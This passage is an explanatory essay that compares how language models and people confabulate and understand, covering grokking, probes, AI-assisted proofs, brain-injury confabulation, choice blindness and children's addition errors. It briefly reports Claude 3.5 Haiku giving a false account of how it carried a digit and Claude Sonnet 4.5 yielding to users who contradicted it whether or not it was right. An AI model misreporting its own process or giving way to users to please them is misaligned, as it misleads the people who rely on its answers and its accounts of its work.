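In the middle period, the network still got the training sums right and new sums wrong, but it was increasingly using the general method for sums it had once recalled. A test of new sums would have shown no progress for thousands of passes. Accuracy on new sums jumped only once the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the general method, were gone. A network can therefore fail a test when a general method is already partly in place, and it can score perfectly on familiar sums from memory alone.

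The same measurements are hard to make in a full-sized model. Nanda and colleagues knew which sums they had trained their network on, and they understood its final method well enough to remove it cleanly. Nobody has a complete list of the sums in a commercial model's training text or a full account of how such a model adds. A large model also learns thousands of skills at different times, so memorizing and generalizing overlap, and several mechanisms may contribute to the same answer.

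Researchers often rely on probes, which can mislead. A probe is itself a trained program, so it may learn to work out a quantity that the model never computes. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, addressed this problem. Jin trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot. At first the model produced random instructions, then programs with correct grammar that did the wrong thing. About three-quarters of the way through training, it began to produce correct programs for more than 90 per cent of prompts. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's activations. To check whether the probe was working out the robot's movements itself, Jin changed the meanings of the instructions. If it was, it should have done as well with the new meanings as with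 the old ones. It did worse, which suggests that the information came from the model.

An internal representation can also be real but faulty. Communications of the ACM reports that Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers behind the potemkin study, and others trained a language model on taxi journeys in New York. The model gave usable routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from it contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. When they added closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. Ordinary journeys would not have revealed the problem. The behavioural test under changed conditions and the examination of the model's internal map both showed a fault, which makes the diagnosis much more secure than either would alone.

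### What new proofs show

The strongest evidence that language models do more than match patterns comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems contributed to proofs of results that had been open for decades. At the start of their paper, Kelly and colleagues cite as examples progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A computer can check the proofs line by line.

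No model could have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them, and fluent imitation could not have got them past a proof checker. To find such a proof, a system has to apply definitions and rules correctly in new combinations, which is a large part of grasping a subject. Yan and colleagues' claim that models match patterns instead of learning rules may describe how the models of 2025 added numbers, but it no longer holds as a general claim about AI systems.

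The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. A checker discards every failed attempt, so the published result does not show how many there were. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one 99.3 per cent of the time. Without a checker to select the valid proofs, on average 99 of every 100 arguments the same system offers will be wrong, and some will look convincing. Proofs of open problems are therefore the same kind of evidence as the 100 per cent figure for being right at least once in Humanity's First Exam.

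Results are less impressive when a model must solve every problem in a fixed set. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of First Proof. Models have improved since, but the gap between a system's best performance and its performance on a given day will probably remain for some time.

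A proof about prime numbers doesn't show how a model adds 445 and 557. Mathematicians tell a story that Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, was asked to name a particular prime number and suggested 57, which is 3 × 19. The mistake is funny because nobody doubts that Grothendieck knew what a prime was.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion, when they may be tired, distracted or short of memory. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows English grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), pointing out that people readily excuse their own errors as failures of performance but treat a machine's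 errors as proof that it lacks competence. Fair comparisons would put people and machines under similar constraints.

The distinction between competence and performance helps explain the results from Humanity's First Exam. A model that answers every kind of question correctly, but only some of the time, usually has the competence but performs unreliably. The distinction also helps explain a failure that Communications of the ACM describes. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University asked models for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but sometimes in too late a layer to use his name to find his mother. A model in that position may know both facts and still give the wrong answer. Letting it write down the singer's name first gives it a second pass through the layers.

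This reasoning can be used to excuse any failure as one of performance rather than competence, but a calculator with a broken adding circuit has no hidden competence in addition. The excuse is reasonable only if we can name the constraint and the model succeeds when we remove it without supplying the missing knowledge. Written steps meet this condition when they fix a lost carry, because they give the model room to work but no new information about the sum.

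The letter sums can still be tested this way. If tokens are the obstacle, putting a space between the letters should help, because the model would then receive them one at a time. If length is the obstacle, accuracy in each column should be high and roughly constant, however long the sum. If a model given short sums, separate letters, a full addition table and plenty of room to write still could not add d c c e and d a e, the failure would be one of competence, however well it adds ordinary digits.

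## How do human confabulation and human understanding compare?

People confabulate too. Doctors first described it in the nineteenth century, in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition.

### False memories after brain damage

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes two women whose doctor asked how their illness had begun. One said that she woke up with a strong headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. The other said that she had a sore throat and couldn't swallow, so she stayed home from school and her mother called the doctor. Both answers sound like ordinary memories. The second was false, but only someone who knew that the woman was 67 and had Korsakoff's syndrome could tell.

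Most clinical confabulations are like hers. In studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, less than 5 per cent of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. In the most common kind, the patient mistakes a habit for a particular event, so the material is real but assigned to the wrong time. Some patients also act on what they say. One tried to leave his hospital room to buy clothes, insisting that a taxi was waiting downstairs.

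Patients who confabulate don't invent answers wherever their memory fails. Asked what they did on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, they tend to say "I don't know", as healthy people do. This contradicts the popular explanation that they invent memories to fill embarrassing gaps. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about his own past, present and future but answered general knowledge questions normally.

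Language models show almost the opposite pattern. They confabulate most about obscure facts, where these patients admit ignorance. They also have no childhood memories to get wrong. The closest thing a model has to a personal past is how it produced an earlier answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described that incorrectly when it said it had carried the 1 in an addition problem.

Other patients confabulate about their bodies. Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke deny it, a condition called anosognosia. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, note that in severe cases a patient asked to clap may claim to have done so. Estimates of how common denial is after right-hemisphere damage range from 13 to 58 per cent, probably because studies differ in which patients they select, how and when they test them, and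 what they count as denial. Some studies include patients who don't mention the paralysis but admit it when asked directly.

One explanation is that the brain normally compares the movement a person intended with the movement that occurred, and that this comparison fails in these patients. Showing them the evidence often doesn't help. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which some patients with right-hemisphere damage still overestimated their ability to do a task just after failing at it. It also describes a woman who believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. After researchers ran cold water into her left ear, which stimulates the right hemisphere, she recognized the arm as her own for up to two hours. She had received no new information about the arm, so a lack of information can't have been the problem.

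Split-brain patients show a third kind of confabulation. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. Marinsek and colleagues, including Michael Gazzaniga, a pioneer of this research, describe the best-known experiment. The patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to pick matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, and when the experimenter asked why he chose those pictures, he said that the chicken matched the claw and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

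The separation is less complete than the story suggests. *Visual integration across fixation* notes growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate things anywhere in their field of view and report them in speech. Even so, the shovel answer is a clear example of an explanation that the speaker could not have known to be true.

### Healthy people explaining themselves

People without brain damage can also give false reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

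In a second study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a task that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were later more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

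When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the reports didn't match the actual effects. For some target words, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue had actually affected, and for others nobody reported one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results show that false reports happen easily but don't show how often they happen in daily life.

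*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. It argues that introspection gives access to the process of deciding, not to what caused that process. A shopper may correctly report having compared the weave of two pairs without knowing that the position of the stockings was the deciding factor. This is a reasonable defence of the shoppers, but it would not apply to Claude, because Claude's account of carrying was a claim about the process itself.

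Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised a stricter test in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, they handed over a photograph and asked people to explain why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 rounds, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph, so people were explaining a choice they had not made. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The reasons people gave for switched photographs were about as detailed and as confident as those for their real choices.

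This effect is called choice blindness. Its advantage over the stocking study is that a reason based on the wrong face cannot have caused the original choice. The same group remarks in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody had built a research programme on it.

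People also overrate how well they understand things. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again. According to the summary in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

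Part of the fall may come from people misreading the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works tend to think of how to use it, which they often do know, and realize only later that the researcher wanted the mechanism. Whatever causes the fall, the illusion differs from the potemkin understanding that Mancoridis and colleagues found in models. Those models could explain a rhyme scheme but failed to use it, whereas people often can't explain a zipper they know how to use.

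### How people monitor what they know

Someone who can't remember the capital of Australia may still be sure they would recognize it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. To measure it, they ask people general-knowledge questions, have them predict whether they would recognize the answers they couldn't recall, and then test them with a list of options. Fleming and Dolan (2012) report in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* that healthy people's judgements of their own memory usually predict how well they perform.

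Two theories explain how people can feel that they know an answer they can't recall. In one, they inspect the memory itself. In the other, they infer that they know the answer from cues such as how easily related facts come to mind. The second theory explains more naturally why the feeling can be wrong, because a cue may have little to do with the fact in question. The ability to judge what one knows is also partly separate from memory. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome had less accurate feelings of knowing than other patients with amnesia, although the two groups recognized as many answers.

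People also keep track of where a memory came from, for instance whether they saw something happen or only imagined it. One theory attributes confabulation to a failure of this source monitoring, but some patients with frontal lobe damage have equally poor source monitoring and don't confabulate.

A narrower version of the idea has done better. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a test in which patients see a long series of pictures and say whether each has already appeared in that series. In the first run, patients can rely on familiarity, because only repeated pictures look familiar. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them look familiar, and patients have to sense whether each has already appeared in the current run or only in the previous one.

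Healthy people find this test easy. Patients with amnesia who don't confabulate do no worse on the second run than on the first. Patients who confabulate and act on their confabulations, however, increasingly claim to have seen pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run. When a patient's performance on the test recovered, the confabulations also stopped.

Schnider concludes that part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes marks memories that don't belong to the present. Recordings from healthy people suggest that it does so within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before they recognize what the memory is. Dalla Barba and La Corte find it hard to see how the brain could verify a memory of last night's dinner so quickly. The speed is less of a problem if, as Schnider proposes, the brain filters memories without examining their content. Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that theories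 of monitoring tend to assume a little person inside the head who already knows which memories are true.

They also disagree about the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that patients can confabulate only if some of it survives, while Schnider reports confabulation in patients with extensive damage to it. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, know of no equivalent of confabulation in patients whose damage is confined to the hippocampus. These patients have lost much of their memory, but their accounts of their lives are sparse rather than false. So memory loss alone doesn't make people confabulate. Most theories hold that some check on what comes to mind must also have failed.

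### What corresponds in a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's known-entity features are a fairly close counterpart to the human feeling of knowing. They can cause errors when a name is familiar but the fact is missing, and according to the cue theory, a person's feeling of knowing goes wrong in the same way.

Human confabulation, though, is a symptom of damage. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome has lost a check that once worked, whereas a base model confabulates as a normal result of training and never had a check that governed what it wrote.

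People and models differ most in source memory. People often remember that they read something in a newspaper or heard it from a friend. Pretraining doesn't require a model to record which passage each fact came from. A model tracks sources better within a conversation, because it can read the text itself and special markers show who wrote what. Even then, it may treat its own inventions as established, as when models on HalluHard repeated incorrect references from their first replies. Schnider describes patients who similarly recall events they have only talked about as if they had experienced them.

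Patients and chatbots also respond to correction in nearly opposite ways. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who feel strongly that they are right and resist being confronted with the truth. A chatbot is more likely to apologize, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to users who contradicted it, whether or not it had been right. In *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"*, Stevan Harnad (2025) attributes this to training that rewards pleasing the user. He also argues that patients defend their stories because they feel the contradiction, whereas a model feels nothing. That claim is much harder to test than the difference in behaviour, which is easy to observe and would be the same whether or not the claim is true.

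I think the best human parallel for a model's false account of its own working is the split-brain patient or the stocking shopper, not the patient with false memories. The system that explains the answer has no access to the process that produced it, so it gives the explanation people usually give. Nisbett and Wilson cite similar evidence from experiments on why bystanders fail to help someone in distress. Participants denied that the presence of other people had influenced them, and outsiders who only read about the experiments predicted that it would have no influence, so the participants' reports were no better than an outsider's guess. Claude learned from human explanations of addition, and it also described its method as an outsider would.

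### How children come to add

Children usually start adding by counting. To add 3 and 8, a young child may count out three blocks, then eight, then all of them. Later the child starts at 3 and counts on eight more. The most efficient version starts from the larger number, so 3 + 8 takes three steps (9, 10, 11). In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that six- and seven-year-olds' answering times rose with the smaller of the two numbers, as expected if they were counting on from the larger.

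Many children work out for themselves that they can add by counting on from the larger number. Groen and Lauren Resnick later taught a few preschool children only to count everything, and about half switched to counting on without instruction. Researchers disagree about whether such children understand why the order doesn't matter, since they may only have noticed that the answer is the same. If they don't understand why, they are using a principle they couldn't state. This differs from Claude's confabulation, in which it described a procedure it apparently hadn't used.

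The psychologist Robert Siegler found that children use a mixture of methods rather than replacing one with the next in stages. The same child may remember the answer to one sum and count on for another, and may go back to counting everything after discovering a better method. This is a little like the small network that learned addition modulo 113, which developed a general method while still using memorized answers. Children need far less material, however. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

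Written addition also requires place value, which takes children years to learn. The educational researcher Constance Kamii had children count 16 counters, write "16", and then use the counters to show what the 1 stands for. Many children in their first years of school point to a single counter, including some who can already add two-digit numbers correctly on paper. Correct sums are therefore imperfect evidence of understanding in people too, which is why teachers also ask children to explain and to use blocks.

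### Slips and bugs

Children's wrong answers to written sums often follow a rule. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described a pupil who wrote 328 + 917 = 1345. The pupil carried correctly but never reset the carry to zero, and so added the 1 from the units column again in the hundreds. Brown and Burton called such faults bugs and wrote software to identify which bug would produce a given set of wrong answers.

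The sum 445 + 557 = 1002 shows how different faults lead to different answers:

| What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Never carries | 992 |
| Writes every column's total in full | 9912 |
| Carries, but adds old carries again in later columns | 1102 |
| Carries correctly, but forgets the carry into the hundreds this once | 902 |

The first three are bugs, and the last is a slip, which means the pupil knows the procedure but made a mistake in carrying it out. A pupil who slips will probably get the sum right next time, and can find the mistake when asked to check. If the pupil has a bug, the same mistake will appear in the next similar sum, and checking won't help because the faulty procedure gives the same result.

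Most of the catalogued bugs concern subtraction. In a common one, the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so 52 − 17 becomes 45. Brown and Kurt VanLehn explained where bugs come from with repair theory. A pupil who has only partly learned a procedure reaches a step they can't do, such as borrowing from a zero, and improvises, perhaps by skipping the step. VanLehn also found that pupils often switch from one bug to another between tests, or even during one. Repair theory predicts this, because the same difficulty can prompt different improvisations. In practice, then, slips and bugs are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

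The model that wrote 902 gave the same answer as a pupil who slipped. Asking the pupil again would correct the slip, but a model that always chooses its most probable token will write 902 every time, as if it had a bug. Yet the error also resembles a slip, because the model may well get the sum right without further teaching if it writes out the columns. A model's error can therefore both recur and be easy to correct, which the usual account of children's errors treats as opposites.

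The two explanations of lost carries also differ in whether the error resembles a bug or a slip. Baeumel and colleagues describe a model that looks only one column ahead and has no step for a carry from further away. This is very close to a bug, and the model's near-random choice when the next column totals 9 even resembles an improvised repair. Wen and colleagues describe a complete procedure that the model applies imprecisely, which sounds more like a slip. GPT-5 tends to misalign long numbers unless their length is a multiple of three. This error recurs like a bug, but no child would make it because it comes from the way the model receives digits.

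People often notice a slip as they make it and slow down afterwards. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, by contrast, models that didn't reason before answering became more likely to make errors after earlier ones. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 largely avoided this, so the difference between people and models isn't fixed.

### Is the likeness telling?

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, thinks that confabulation makes language models more like people. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he called it a normal feature of human memory. He argues that brains and neural networks both store memories in the strengths of connections rather than in files, so remembering always means reconstructing, and the same process produces both true and false memories.

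Hinton's favourite example is John Dean, a White House lawyer who testified in 1973 about his meetings with President Nixon over the Watergate break-in. Dean seemed to remember the conversations in remarkable detail. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with recordings of the meetings and found that Dean had misremembered much of the wording, and even what happened at particular meetings. But Dean was right that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon knew of it. He was apparently trying to tell the truth, and nobody concludes from his errors that he didn't understand what was going on.

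The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that similar errors can have different causes. People say false things for many reasons, including lying and misremembering, and a language model's errors need not come from any of them. Marcus gives the example of a model that claimed he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He never had one, so the error did not come from a faded or confused memory. He expects better results from a differently built AI that treats facts as "first-class citizens", storing them explicitly so that it can check its statements against them.

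A reader of Marcus's post made the same point about invented court cases. A person who confabulated a case would have a false memory of it, whereas a chatbot produces a new citation that looks like the ones it has learned from. Harnad adds that a model's words are "ungrounded". People learn many of their words through contact with the things they refer to, and can check those things when in doubt.

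Hinton's side has a good answer to the demand for a checked record: people don't carry one in their heads either. The recordings, not his own memory, corrected Dean. People rely on notebooks, libraries and each other, and a model can use a search engine or a calculator in much the same way. Marcus's side can answer that access to a record isn't enough if the system misreports what it finds. Several readers of the post raised this problem with retrieval, and later results partly support them, since models with search still often made claims on HalluHard that went beyond what their cited sources supported.

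Hinton is right that confabulation doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, because by that argument Dean would lack understanding too. But the clinical evidence counts against the idea that models confabulate for the same reasons people do, since patients who confabulate about their own lives can have quite normal general knowledge. Marcus is right that models have no separate store of verified facts, but this can't be the whole difference, because healthy people lack one too and still say "I don't know" to questions about Mexican presidents. In healthy people, a sense of not knowing is better connected to the decision to stay silent, and developers can improve that connection in a model without rebuilding the model around a database.

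### People and models side by side

Very few studies have given people and models the same test under the same conditions, so the last column of the table separates what researchers have measured from what they infer from design or everyday experience.

| | People | Models | Measured or argued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source memory | Healthy people rarely confuse the two runs of Schnider's test | Pretraining keeps no reliable record of where a fact came from, though search can supply a source | Measured for people; argued for models, from how training works |
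| Error detection | Judgements of one's own memory usually predict performance | Internal signals help rank answers by risk, but stated confidence is often too high | Measured, mostly on different tests; on ConfidenceBench, one volunteer scored 0.105 and the best models 0.103 |
| Learning from one correction | Can last for years, though patients who confabulate resist it | Lasts for the conversation, unless software saves a note or developers retrain the model | Clinicians have observed patients' resistance; the rest is argued |
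| Consistency | Only moderate when people faced questions they had already got wrong | The five best models passed 85.8 per cent of question families on Humanity's First Exam | Measured separately, so the results are not comparable |
| Breadth | Most people know a few subjects well | Claude Fable 5.2 got 79 per cent right on AA-Omniscience v1.1 without tools | Measured for models; argued for people |
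| Speed | A long written answer takes minutes or hours | A long written answer often takes seconds | Argued from everyday use |
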